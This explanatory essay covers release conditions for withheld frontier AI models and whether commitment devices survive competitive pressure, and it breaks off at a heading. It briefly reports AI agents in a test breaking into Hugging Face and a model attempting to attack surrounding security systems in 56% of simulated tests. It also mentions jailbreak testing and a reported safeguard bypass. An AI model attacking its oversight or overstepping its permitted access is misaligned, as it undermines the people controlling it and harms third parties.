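# Release conditions for withheld AI models, and whether they survive competition

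## What is a withheld model, and what is a release condition?

A withheld model is a finished AI model that its developer keeps from general use, usually because the developer thinks people could do serious harm with it. Selected users may still have access. A release condition is a statement, made while the developer is withholding the model, of what must be true before release. Release here means making the model available to any paying or registered user.

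In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) limited it to about fifty organisations that build or defend important software. Nine weeks later the company put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". OpenAI followed a similar course with GPT-6 Astra. In August it warned that the model might reach the level of hacking ability it calls Critical and slowed the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. On September 1 OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released the model two days later.

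A safeguard is any measure that prevents a released model from being misused or causing harm. Examples include training the model to refuse certain requests and using classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block such requests. For both releases, the company that built the safeguards also decided that they were good enough. Either release could have been principled or a capitulation. A release is principled if the lab met a condition it had set beforehand, or changed that condition because the facts about harm changed. It is a capitulation if the lab released the model under pressure, with the condition unmet or quietly lowered. To tell which occurred, an outsider needs to know what the lab was withholding and under what condition it had said it would release it.

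### Ways of holding a model back

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed, through staged and hosted access, to models that anyone can download and modify. Developers who think a model is dangerous have mostly used four arrangements.

The simplest way to withhold a model is to let nobody outside the company use it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that people at both have debated whether to keep future frontier models internal for good. This protects against malicious customers but does much less to prevent harm from the model itself. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into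 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI's investigation traced the intrusion mainly to a research model that only its own staff could use, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026).

A developer can instead give selected partners access to the model. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and in June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. This is usually called trusted access when a lab accepts applications and vets the applicants, often lifting some safeguards for those it approves.

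A model is harder to classify as released or withheld when the lab releases it but withholds some of its capabilities. Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about hacking, or most requests about biology and chemistry, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions. OpenAI likewise sold Astra widely but kept its advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers.

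The oldest of the four is to publish smaller versions first. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator. Its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), says the gaps between versions gave time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. The largest version came out 264 days after the announcement, by Commey's count. Staged release now covers any release in steps, whether by model size, user group or capability, as long as there is a decision at each step. Anthropic also rolled Fable 5 out to subscribers in stages, but it did so because it was short of computing capacity, so that rollout doesn't count as withholding.

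### Hosted access and downloadable weights

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. A developer can offer hosted access, keeping the weights on machines it controls and letting users send requests, or it can make the model open-weight by publishing the weights for anyone to download.

Nobody can reverse the second choice. Sites that host the files can take them down, which stops many casual users, but copies survive elsewhere, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. Anyone with a copy can also remove the safeguards. If the developer later finds a flaw, it can offer a corrected version but can't make people install it. The host of a closed model can fix the flaw for every user at once.

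The host can also switch the model off, which *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) described as something closed developers could do "in theory". Anthropic did so on June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, a US government order had barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that global access was restored on July 1.

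Hosted release is still only partly reversible. After a model is withdrawn, people still know the software flaws they found with it, and competitors still have the answers they collected to train their own models (a practice known as distillation). Thieves may also copy the weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025. Recall is also disruptive. Anthropic complied with the June order but protested against "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

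Because of this difference, a release condition has to cover more for open weights than for a hosted model, which the lab can monitor and correct after release. Before publishing weights, the lab has to settle everything, including how the model behaves once someone has removed its safeguards. For this reason, OpenAI tried retraining its gpt-oss models for harmful purposes before it published them in 2025. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends opening access gradually, so that developers and defenders can watch each step. Some developers leave little time for this. The Chinese company Moonshot offered hosted access to its Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later.

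### The reason and the condition

A lab's reason for withholding a model describes the model as it is now, while a release condition states the future circumstances in which the lab would release it. Labs tend to publish both in the same announcement, and a reader who finds the reason convincing can easily miss how little the condition commits anyone to.

Suppose a lab writes, "This model can break into most hospital networks without human help. We will release it when appropriate protections are in place." Anyone with access to the model can test the first sentence, but nobody can test whether the condition in the second has been met, because it leaves open which protections count, against what sort of attacker, and who decides. The lab could declare the condition met next week or in five years without contradicting anything it wrote. It would face few consequences for breaking such a loose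 condition, because nobody could show that it had.

Real release conditions are often worded much like the invented ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to delay deployment "until risks are mitigated". It scored the developer at 10% on the relevant criterion because the developer set no threshold for how much mitigation would be enough.

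Anthropic's April announcement was more specific. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its "large increase in capabilities", according to the technical report published with the model. The company said that before wider release it needed "to make progress in developing" safeguards that would detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and that it would try new ones first on a less capable model. This condition identifies what has to change but not how much progress is enough. Anthropic also said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available; its hopes for wider release concerned "Mythos-class models". A condition therefore also has to specify which models it covers, or a lab can honour it for one model while selling a closely related one.

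### What a condition can refer to

Four things can appear in a release condition: the model, its safeguards, the readiness of the outside world, and the behaviour of other developers.

Conditions about the model usually borrow from a frontier safety policy, a lab's published rules for managing severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation group METR, lists twelve developers that have one. These policies center on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the lab must apply stronger safeguards. For example, a model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

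A threshold like this works better as a reason to withhold a model than as a condition for releasing it. Finished models do not usually become less capable, so a model could meet the condition only if the lab retrained it or found that it had overestimated the model's abilities. Evidence about how the model behaves is more useful. OpenAI set traps in a simulated hacking test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and Astra did in none.

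Safeguards were the stated reason for both releases in 2026. The most important test here is resistance to jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only one particular behaviour, but a universal jailbreak is a single method that works reliably across many harmful requests. Before the launch of Fable 5, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bounty programme without finding one, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually succeed. A lab therefore cannot sensibly promise that no universal jailbreak exists, but it can promise that testers with a certain level of skill and a certain amount of time will have failed to find one. The condition is stronger when the testers are more skilled and have more time.

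The outside world's readiness is a matter of whether people can withstand what the model makes possible. For a hacking model that mostly means repairing software. Commey suggests concrete milestones, such as tested patches and support for organisations that could not otherwise deploy them, and gives the underlying requirement as an inequality:

T_P < min(T_S, τ)

Here T_P is the time at which the selected defenders finish installing protection, T_S the time at which capable adversaries get an equivalent model elsewhere, and τ the date of public release. If defenders finish at a constant rate μ and adversaries succeed at a constant rate λ, the probability that the defenders win the race is

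μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's illustrative value for λ is 0.95 a year. If defenders need six months on average (μ = 2) and the lab releases after six months, the probability is about 52%. If the lab never releases, it rises only to 68%, because adversaries may find a substitute. Halving the defenders' average time to three months, with release still at six, gives 74%. On these numbers, faster patching raises the probability more than longer withholding does. The inputs are guesses, but they fit Anthropic's report in June that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that the bottleneck had become checking, disclosing and repairing them.

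A condition can also depend on what other developers have released. Such conditions usually rely on marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already cause. The argument is that withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic made a similar argument in June, when it said that its safeguards made Fable's risks comparable to those of models already in use across the industry.

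The argument's strength depends on who can get the substitute. In Commey's model, the chance that a group still lacks one after t years is e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which that group obtains substitutes. At the paper's baseline rates, 39% of sophisticated adversaries would still lack one after a year, compared with 50% of ordinary defenders. Casual attackers have few other routes, so a release would give them nearly the full benefit. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many releases that each add a small marginal risk can together raise total risk a great deal. A condition of this kind can also be met even if the lab has done nothing to make its own model safer.

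### What pushes on a condition

Money is the most obvious pressure to release a withheld model, because the developer has already paid to train it and earns nothing from the general public while it is withheld. Commey writes a lab's private interest as its profit minus χ times the total harm, where χ is the share of the harm that the lab itself expects to bear. When χ is small, a release can benefit the lab and still be bad for everyone else. But the financial incentive does not always favour release, because restricted access can bring in high prices and keep customers dependent. After their free credits ran out, Mythos Preview's partners paid Anthropic more than twice what it later charged for Fable 5.

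Waiting costs a lab more revenue once a rival launches, since customers can leave. Replication, meaning that others acquire the same dangerous ability, affects the potential harm as well as the revenue. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards. Those developers were still well behind at the time. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites a test on which Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. A rival's launch and replication often happen on the same day, so a lab that releases its model because of the launch can truthfully cite replication too.

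Customers also press for access, and some have a good case. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools to defend themselves, but it had admitted about two hundred organisations to its programme. Investors want a return on models that cost a great deal to build. Employees with direct knowledge of the unreleased models told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety. Anthropic replied that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

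Governments can push for restriction as well as release. The June order against Fable 5 came after Amazon researchers reported a way round its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that the technique exposed nothing dangerous, and that every other model the company tested could reproduce the one working exploit in the report. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests, and the government lifted the controls. The company also promised designated officials early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so they can test the models and their safeguards before broad release.

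## Why are promises to hold back hard to keep, and what makes one binding?

Most of the pressure to release a withheld model builds after the lab has made its promise, as customers learn what the model can do and rivals get closer to matching it. A lab could therefore set a release condition sincerely and, months later, have good reasons of its own to abandon it. Economists use the term time inconsistency for this problem, in which the plan that is best when someone makes it is no longer best when it is time to act.

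### Time inconsistency

The classic treatment, *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), concerns governments. In one example, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams there. But if people build anyway, protecting the houses becomes the better choice. People can foresee this, so they build, and the army engineers then put up levees. Patents raise the same problem. The promise of a monopoly encourages invention, but once an invention exists, the public would gain if the government cancelled the patent and let everyone copy it.

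The government in these examples is well informed and benevolent, and its goals never change. Kydland and Prescott stress that it isn't short-sighted either. The trouble comes from the order of events, which a version with two periods makes clear. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies in the two periods, x₁ and x₂ the public's decisions, and S the resulting welfare. People look ahead, so their first decision depends on the policy they expect later: x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂). Their second is x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). A government that could fix π₂ in advance would choose it so that

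∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0

A government that waits until the second period to choose its policy sets only the first two terms to zero. It ignores the last term, the value of having had people expect a certain policy, because people have already made their first-period decisions, x₁. Kydland and Prescott call a policy chosen this way "consistent" and show that it is generally worse than the one the government would have fixed at the start.

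When an AI lab promises to withhold a model, it benefits from what other people do because they believe the promise. Legislators may put off a law, cautious employees may stay, and a government may share intelligence about threats. By the time the lab can release the model, it has already had these benefits, and keeping the promise mostly means losing revenue. If the others foresee this, they won't trust the promise in the first place, so being unable to bind itself hurts the lab too.

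The flood plain example also has a more direct parallel. Suppose a lab says it will withhold a hacking model until software companies have repaired the flaws the model can find. A company that believes this has less reason to hurry, because withholding the model protects it. The lab then must choose between waiting for the slowest companies and releasing the model while they are still exposed.

Time inconsistency in this strict sense can arise without any unexpected event. A rival's launch adds to the problem by raising what the lab can earn from releasing its model. But labs can anticipate such launches, and a promise that lasts only until the first one holds only while it is easy to keep.

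### When breaking a promise pays

A lab that cares only about its own interests keeps its promise if breaking it would cost at least as much as it would bring in:

p × F ≥ G

Here p is the probability that outsiders detect the breach, F is the penalty the lab then suffers, and G is the lab's gain from releasing the model before meeting the condition.

In an invented example, a lab that breaks its promise has a 0.8 chance (p) of paying a $1 billion penalty (F), so its expected penalty is $0.8 billion. While the lab has no close rival, it would gain only $0.5 billion from early release, so it keeps its promise. Then a competitor launches a similar model and customers start to leave, which raises the gain from early release to $3 billion. The lab would now come out $2.2 billion ahead by breaking its promise, though nobody there has become less honest or less worried about the model. With p unchanged,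 F would have to be at least $3.75 billion to hold the lab to its promise.

The release itself is public, so outsiders have to detect only that the condition was unmet. The chance that they could show this, p, depends heavily on how the condition is worded. If the lab promised only "appropriate protections", p might be 0.3. The expected penalty would then be $0.3 billion, and a gain of $0.5 billion would be enough for the lab to break its promise before any rival had launched.

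The only penalty for breaking a promise may be lost trust. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, observes that many agreements hold only because each side expects future dealings to be worth more than the immediate gain from cheating. If trust is worth $0.2 billion a year to the invented lab indefinitely, and the lab discounts the future at 20% a year, losing that trust costs it $0.2 billion ÷ 0.2, or $1 billion. A lab that thinks the next two years will decide the whole industry discounts the future more steeply. At 50% a year, the same trust is worth only $0.4 billion, and the expected penalty falls to $0.32 billion. Competition can therefore both raise the gain from breaking a promise and shrink the penalty.

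### Ways to bind oneself

A commitment device is an arrangement that penalizes breaking one's own promise or makes breaking it impossible. The usual example is Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Schelling showed that losing a choice can be an advantage in dealing with other people, because someone who remains free to choose may have only what he called the "freedom to capitulate".

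In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, so a refusal to go higher isn't convincing. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and must forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000, any higher price would cost the buyer more than the house is worth. The seller can then only accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet works because it changes the buyer's incentives and the seller can see that it has.

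Much of Schelling's essay concerns what makes such a device work, and most of it applies to release conditions. A person can stake a reputation on a promise only if both the promise and the outcome are public. The terms should refer to visible acts and leave little room for judgment, since any loophole that others can see weakens the commitment from the start. If the parties can't observe what matters, they may have to substitute something they can observe, even if it is somewhat arbitrary, as when an employer pays a salesman by sales instead of effort. Schelling also expects someone who has decided to concede to look for an excuse, preferably a "rationalized reinterpretation of the original commitment". A lab whose condition mentions "robust" safeguards has such an excuse, because it can decide afterwards what the word meant.

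Schelling also recommends dividing a large commitment into small ones. Two parties who wouldn't trust each other with a million dollars may trust each other with the first of many small payments, and each payment that arrives makes the next more believable. A lab withholding a model could similarly promise to publish specific test results on set dates. Missing a date would be a small breach, but it would give outsiders evidence about whether the lab keeps its promises well before the release.

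A lab can also show that it is serious by spending money. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) compares two ways in which national leaders make threats believable. They can tie their hands by doing something that will hurt them later if they back down, such as making a public pledge that voters will punish them for breaking. Or they can sink costs by spending money now, for example on mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method. They do better on average by tying their hands, but this also creates a greater risk of war, because a leader who would be punished for backing down may end up fighting.

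Only one of the two methods changes the inequality p × F ≥ G. Suppose the invented lab spends $1 billion on security and testing before it announces a release condition. Outsiders may reasonably conclude that it takes the danger seriously. But the money is gone whether or not the lab keeps its promise, so the spending changes neither side of the inequality, and the lab still breaks its promise when the gain reaches $3 billion. If it instead agrees to forfeit another $3 billion for a proven breach, F rises to $4 billion, the expected penalty rises to $3.2 billion, and the lab keeps its promise.

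Real actions often both cost money whatever happens and change the later decision. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising an army does both, because it also improves the chance of winning a war. Once a model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible again. Spending on AI safeguards also has both effects, but its effect on the later decision may work against the promise to hold back. Better safeguards make release safer and easier to defend in public, so a lab that has paid for them has more reason to release than before, whether or not they are good enough.

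A hostage is something valuable that one party hands over and loses if it breaks the agreement, which makes it a more forceful version of tied hands. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) applied the idea to trade between companies, where one side has often made a specialised investment that it cannot recover if the other backs out. Exchanging hostages can make both sides willing to deal. Businesses use money or assets instead of people, and the ideal hostage is worth a lot to the giver but little to the holder, so the holder isn't tempted to keep it on a pretext. A lab might place cash in escrow, or agree to lose the right to sell a profitable older model if it breaks its promise.

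Handing over a hostage can fail to make a promise binding. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* recounts a case from England's twelfth-century civil war, in which a nobleman named John gave his son William to King Stephen as a hostage in exchange for a respite. John used the time to bring in supplies and troops. When Stephen returned and threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he could make more sons. Stephen had overestimated how much John valued William, and he was also unwilling to carry out the threat. A penalty for AI labs could fail for the same two reasons. A fine of $1 billion may be trivial next to the revenue at stake, and a government that relies on a lab's models may not want to punish the lab.

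Scholars disagree about how often anyone makes binding commitments at all. Reiter (2025), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on the Cold War, argues that Schelling's ideas describe what states could do much better than they describe what states did. In Reiter's account, leaders kept their commitments flexible because they feared being dragged into the wrong war. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) describes a similar reluctance in governments that promise to hold their exchange rate steady, and gives the penalty for breaking a strong commitment as a main reason policymakers avoid making one. If labs behave like governments, most will choose release conditions they can abandon with little penalty. Accepting a condition with a heavy penalty therefore tells outsiders more about a lab's intentions than a long description of its concern.

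The social theorist Jon Elster, who did much to popularise the Ulysses comparison, later doubted that it applied to politics. In *Preface and Acknowledgments*, Elster (2000) partly credits this change to a remark by the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip that political actors only ever want to tie other people's hands. Elster thought this too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that constitutions are mainly acts of self-binding. In *Ulises revisitado*, he gives the example of the French constitution of 1791, which barred the king from bringing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its consent. The assembly wrote that rule without the king's involvement, after he had threatened it with troops.

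Labs deserve the same suspicion. A company with a large lead may support strict release rules because they would slow its competitors more than itself. The people who write a company's safety policy may mainly want to restrain its future leaders. Such rules can still be good, but the people they bind never agreed to them and will probably look for ways around them.

### Who could waive the promise

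Schelling noticed a weakness in the house buyer's bet. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel it, and threaten to sell for $16,000 if the third party refuses. At that price the buyer has kept to the terms and the third party gets nothing, so the third party does better to take the money. More generally, a promise fails through renegotiation if everyone who can enforce it would rather waive it.

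Suppose the invented lab has agreed to pay a large business customer $5 billion if it releases its withheld model too early. With p at 0.8, the expected penalty is $4 billion, which should deter early release even after the rival's launch makes release worth $3 billion. But if access to the model is worth $1 billion to the customer, early release creates $4 billion of value for the two of them together, and they can cancel the agreement and share the gain. Making the penalty payable to a charity that has no use for the model wouldn't solve the problem. The charity receives nothing as long as the lab keeps its promise, so it has a reason to accept $1 billion to waive the penalty. The people the model might harm have no say in either bargain.

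Schelling suggests two remedies. A person could make the same bet with so many people that buying them all off would cost too much, or bet with an institution whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. A third possibility, for a withheld model, is to give the right to people who would suffer if the release went badly. They might still sell it, but they would demand a price that reflected the expected harm.

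A release condition that exists only in a lab's own policy is weaker than any of these, because the lab can waive it alone. The lab may not even need to break its policy if it can amend it first. Elster describes how parliaments in India and Austria responded to courts striking down laws as unconstitutional by amending the constitution, which followed every formal rule but meant the constitution no longer restrained them.

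The usual protection against this is to make amendment slow. Norway requires one parliament to propose a constitutional amendment and a later one to adopt it. Kydland and Prescott suggested that changes to economic rules take effect only after two years, and wanted the rules to be simple enough that any departure would be obvious. Two years would be a very long delay in AI, but even two or three months' notice would stop a lab from lowering a condition and meeting it in the same week. Elster warns against making rules too hard to change. Tocqueville, who helped draft the French constitution of 1848, came to think it less dangerous to make orderly change easy than to try to make a form of government permanent, since people who are bound too tightly may reject the rules altogether.

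### The price of an escape clause

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates are supposed to know whether to trust the Ulysses who ordered them to keep him tied or the one who is now shouting to be untied. In the myth the answer is easy, because everyone knows in advance that the song will destroy his judgment. A lab that wants to break its promise may be giving in to pressure, but it may also have learned, for example, that the model is less dangerous than it seemed or that defenders have repaired most of the flaws the model could exploit. A promise rigid enough to withstand all pressure would also prevent the lab from releasing the model for good reasons.

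Economists studying central banks describe a trade-off between credibility and flexibility. A government that controls interest rates is tempted to create surprise inflation, because that briefly raises employment. Workers and companies expect this and raise wages and prices in advance, so inflation rises without any gain in employment. One remedy is to hand the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, but such a banker will also do too little in a severe recession.

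Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model adds an escape clause, a term written in advance that permits departure from a promise in stated circumstances or for a stated penalty. The government can dismiss the central banker, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. In ordinary times the penalty outweighs anything the government would gain, so it leaves the banker alone and inflation stays low. When a shock is extreme enough to make dismissal worth the penalty, the banker gives way just far enough to avoid being dismissed. The best penalty in this model is above zero but finite, because the government would interfere constantly if there were no penalty and could never respond to a disaster if the penalty were infinite.

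The invented lab's promise could include an escape clause that lets it release the model early if it openly pays $2 billion. On its own, the clause would change nothing, because breaking the promise without paying has an expected cost of only $0.8 billion. An escape clause works only if cheating costs more than using it. If the penalty for a proven breach rose to $5 billion, the expected cost of cheating would be $4 billion. The lab would then keep its promise if it stood to gain $0.5 billion from early release. If it stood to gain $3 billion, it would pay the $2 billion, release the model openly and be $1 billion better off.

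That looks like Lohmann's result, because the lab is bound in ordinary times and free in extreme ones. But the extreme event here is a large profit, which is little evidence of whether release is safe. The table shows four situations, with amounts in billions of dollars. For simplicity, the lab bears none of the harm in any of them.

| Situation | Gain to the lab | Harm to others | What the lab does | Result |
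|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival has launched; attackers already have an equivalent model | 3 | 0.2 | Pays 2 and releases | Reasonable release |
| Rival has launched; attackers still lack an equivalent | 3 | 10 | Pays 2 and releases | Harmful release |
| No rival; defenders have repaired the flaws | 1 | 0 | Withholds | Pointless delay |
| No rival; flaws remain | 1 | 10 | Withholds | Reasonable delay |

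The lab does the same thing in the first two rows, although the harm is fifty times greater in the second. Raising the escape cost to $4 billion would stop both releases, and cutting it to $0.5 billion would allow all four. No single escape cost separates the safe releases from the dangerous ones, because the lab's decision depends on its own gain and not on the harm. Lohmann's clause works better because a severe recession hurts both the public and the government's own standing, so the government most wants to escape when escaping does the most good.

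A lab that bore part of the harm would behave somewhat more like that government. In the second row, its net gain after paying for the escape is $3 billion − $2 billion = $1 billion, so it would withhold the model if it expected to bear more than a tenth of the $10 billion in harm. Without liability on that scale, the clause needs both a price and a trigger based on a fact about harm that outsiders can verify. Confirmation by independent testers that attackers can already do this with a public model would separate the first row from the second, but a competitor's release of a comparable model would not be enough to distinguish them.

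### Races between labs

So far this section has treated the rival's launch as an outside event, but rivals respond to each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and taking precautions slows a team down. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 in a disaster, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

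If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each one chooses

s = μ/(ne)

up to the maximum of 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and five teams choose 1/5. A team benefits from its own caution only if it wins, and with more rivals it wins less often. Extra teams do not make matters worse in every version of the model. When each team knows only its own capability and enmity is low, an additional competitor can slightly reduce the risk, because the best of many teams is likely to be more capable and can afford more caution.

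Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude, surprisingly, that the danger rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team can be cautious only up to the point where the runner-up would have reason to cut corners to overtake it. The leader's safety level is then s = Δ/e, where Δ is the size of its lead. For two teams with the same values as before, the average lead is 1/3, so average safety falls from 1/2 to 1/3. A lab far ahead of its rivals can keep a demanding promise, but its caution shrinks in proportion as the gap closes.

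This is compatible with the earlier inequality, in which outsiders need information to catch a breach, because the two concern different facts. In the race model, the dangerous information is how close the competitors are. To enforce a release condition, outsiders need to know whether the safeguards meet the agreed standard, which a lab could show to an independent tester without revealing how far ahead it is.

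The model also assumes a single race with one prize, in which the winning team loses everything if there is a disaster. Labs in 2026 compete over a long series of AI models, and second place can still be very profitable, so there is less pressure to win any single race. But harm from a released AI model falls largely on people outside the lab, so a real lab may have less reason for caution than the teams in the model.

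Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield question whether labs have to take the payoffs as given. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), they treat safety as a collective action problem, in which each company would prefer that all of them be careful but may gain by being careless alone. Consider two labs, each deciding whether to withhold a dangerous model. Let q be the probability that the other lab withholds. Withholding is the better choice if

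qa + (1 − q)b > qc + (1 − q)d

where a is a lab's payoff if both withhold, b if it withholds alone, c if it releases alone and d if both release. With invented payoffs of a = 3, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 1, the left side is 3q and the right side is 3q + 1. Releasing is always better, however much the labs trust each other. But suppose customers or regulators penalise a lab that releases alone, reducing c from 4 to 2. The right side becomes q + 1, and withholding is better whenever q is above one half. Trust has started to matter because the payoffs changed.

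Askell, Brundage and Hadfield identify five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate, each corresponding to a term in the inequality: more trust in each other, larger gains from cooperating together, smaller losses from being the only careful one, smaller gains from cheating, and greater harm to all of them if cooperation breaks down. They suggest joint work on safety research, more outside oversight and incentives to follow common standards. They also recommend correcting exaggerated beliefs about races, since a lab that wrongly thinks its rivals will never hold back has a low q and may start the race it feared. A lab can also make its promise depend on what rivals do, although that gives them some control over when the promise ends.

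The argument shows that a race is avoidable, but labs may still race, because someone has to reduce c and the labs with the most to gain from releasing alone have the least reason to help. Adding competitors makes this harder, since one lab that ignores the arrangement can raise the gain from release for all the others.

### How a lab differs from a central bank

Much of the theory of commitment comes from monetary policy, which is a misleading comparison for AI labs in several ways. A central bank has no competitor that can issue the same currency and take its customers. It also makes similar decisions many times a year, so it can build a reputation for restraint while the stakes are modest. A lab makes a few large decisions about very different models. It may keep its word on several models that matter little commercially, then face a decision about one worth far more than the reputation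 it has earned.

Outsiders can also check a central bank's promise of 2% inflation against the published rate. Outcomes are a less reliable test of an AI lab's promise, because a lab that released a model with weak safeguards may go a year without a visible disaster, and a lab with strong ones may have a serious incident. Investigators may also struggle to establish which company's model an attacker used.

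The most important difference between a central bank and a lab is who is harmed when people stop believing its promises. When the public stops trusting a central bank, workers demand higher wages and companies raise prices immediately, which disrupts the bank's own plans. A lab's customers don't react in a comparable way. Someone who doubts that a model met its release condition may still buy it because it writes good code, and the broken promise harms whoever an attacker targets. Also, the government and the banker in Lohmann's model are separate and can check each other, while in a lab the same executives may write the condition, judge whether the model has met it and decide whether to set it aside.

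Outside institutions can hold a company to a promise more easily than they can a state. Elster notes that an individual can hand control to such an institution, for example by buying a certificate that cannot be cashed for a year, but that a society has almost nothing outside itself to bind it, apart from bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. A lab is subject to courts and governments it doesn't control, so it can sign a contract that a judge will enforce against it, provided the other party doesn't want the model released early.

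## How did earlier decisions to hold models back end?

OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 nine months after withholding it. Google kept its chatbots mostly in-house for years, then opened one to the public less than four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. OpenAI still restricts the voice cloning it previewed in 2024, although startups were already selling voice cloning by then. Both companies gave reasons for holding back, but only OpenAI named specific safeguards that a wide release should have, and only for voice cloning.

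### GPT-2 in four steps

GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text, and in early 2019 it could write longer coherent passages than earlier models. OpenAI trained it in four sizes, from 124 million parameters (124M) to 1.5 billion (1.5B), and on February 14 it published only the smallest. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes its staff's worry that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. The table shows what OpenAI said about further releases at each step.

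| 2019 | Version released | What OpenAI said about the larger versions |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124M | It would publicly discuss its strategy again in six months |
| May | 355M | It hoped research on bias, detection and misuse would give it the confidence to publish them |
| August | 774M | It planned to release the 1.5B version in a few months, unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M version changed its mind |
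| November | 1.5B | None remained |

In February, OpenAI set no release condition and did not promise that it would ever release the full model. It first used the term "staged release" in May, when it updated the original announcement. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described this as a revised stance.

The May update also listed factors OpenAI had weighed in releasing the 355M version, including how easily people could generate coherent text with each model size, how soon others might publish something similar, and how much demand there was for good uses. OpenAI did not say how much each factor counted or what result would have stopped the release. Until August, OpenAI had been looking for evidence that would justify releasing the largest version. From then on, it would release that version unless evidence emerged against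 doing so, but it did not say how much misuse, or what sort of finding, would be enough to stop the release.

Preventing misuse was only one of OpenAI's reasons for holding the model back. For *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane interviewed OpenAI staff, identified by pseudonyms, about the decision. A senior staff member recalled that the fake news the model wrote had alarmed colleagues, but that the lab also wanted to make a symbolic break with the field's habit of publishing everything. Staff thought researchers should get used to holding models back before the models became really dangerous. OpenAI also wanted to frame the debate before someone else did, and staff were watching Google, whose researchers had mentioned in January 2019 that a related system might generate "realistic, long articles".

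If the aim was to set a precedent, completing the staged release in an orderly way would serve that aim whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous. The November decision is therefore weaker evidence of how OpenAI judged the model's risks.

### The evidence in November

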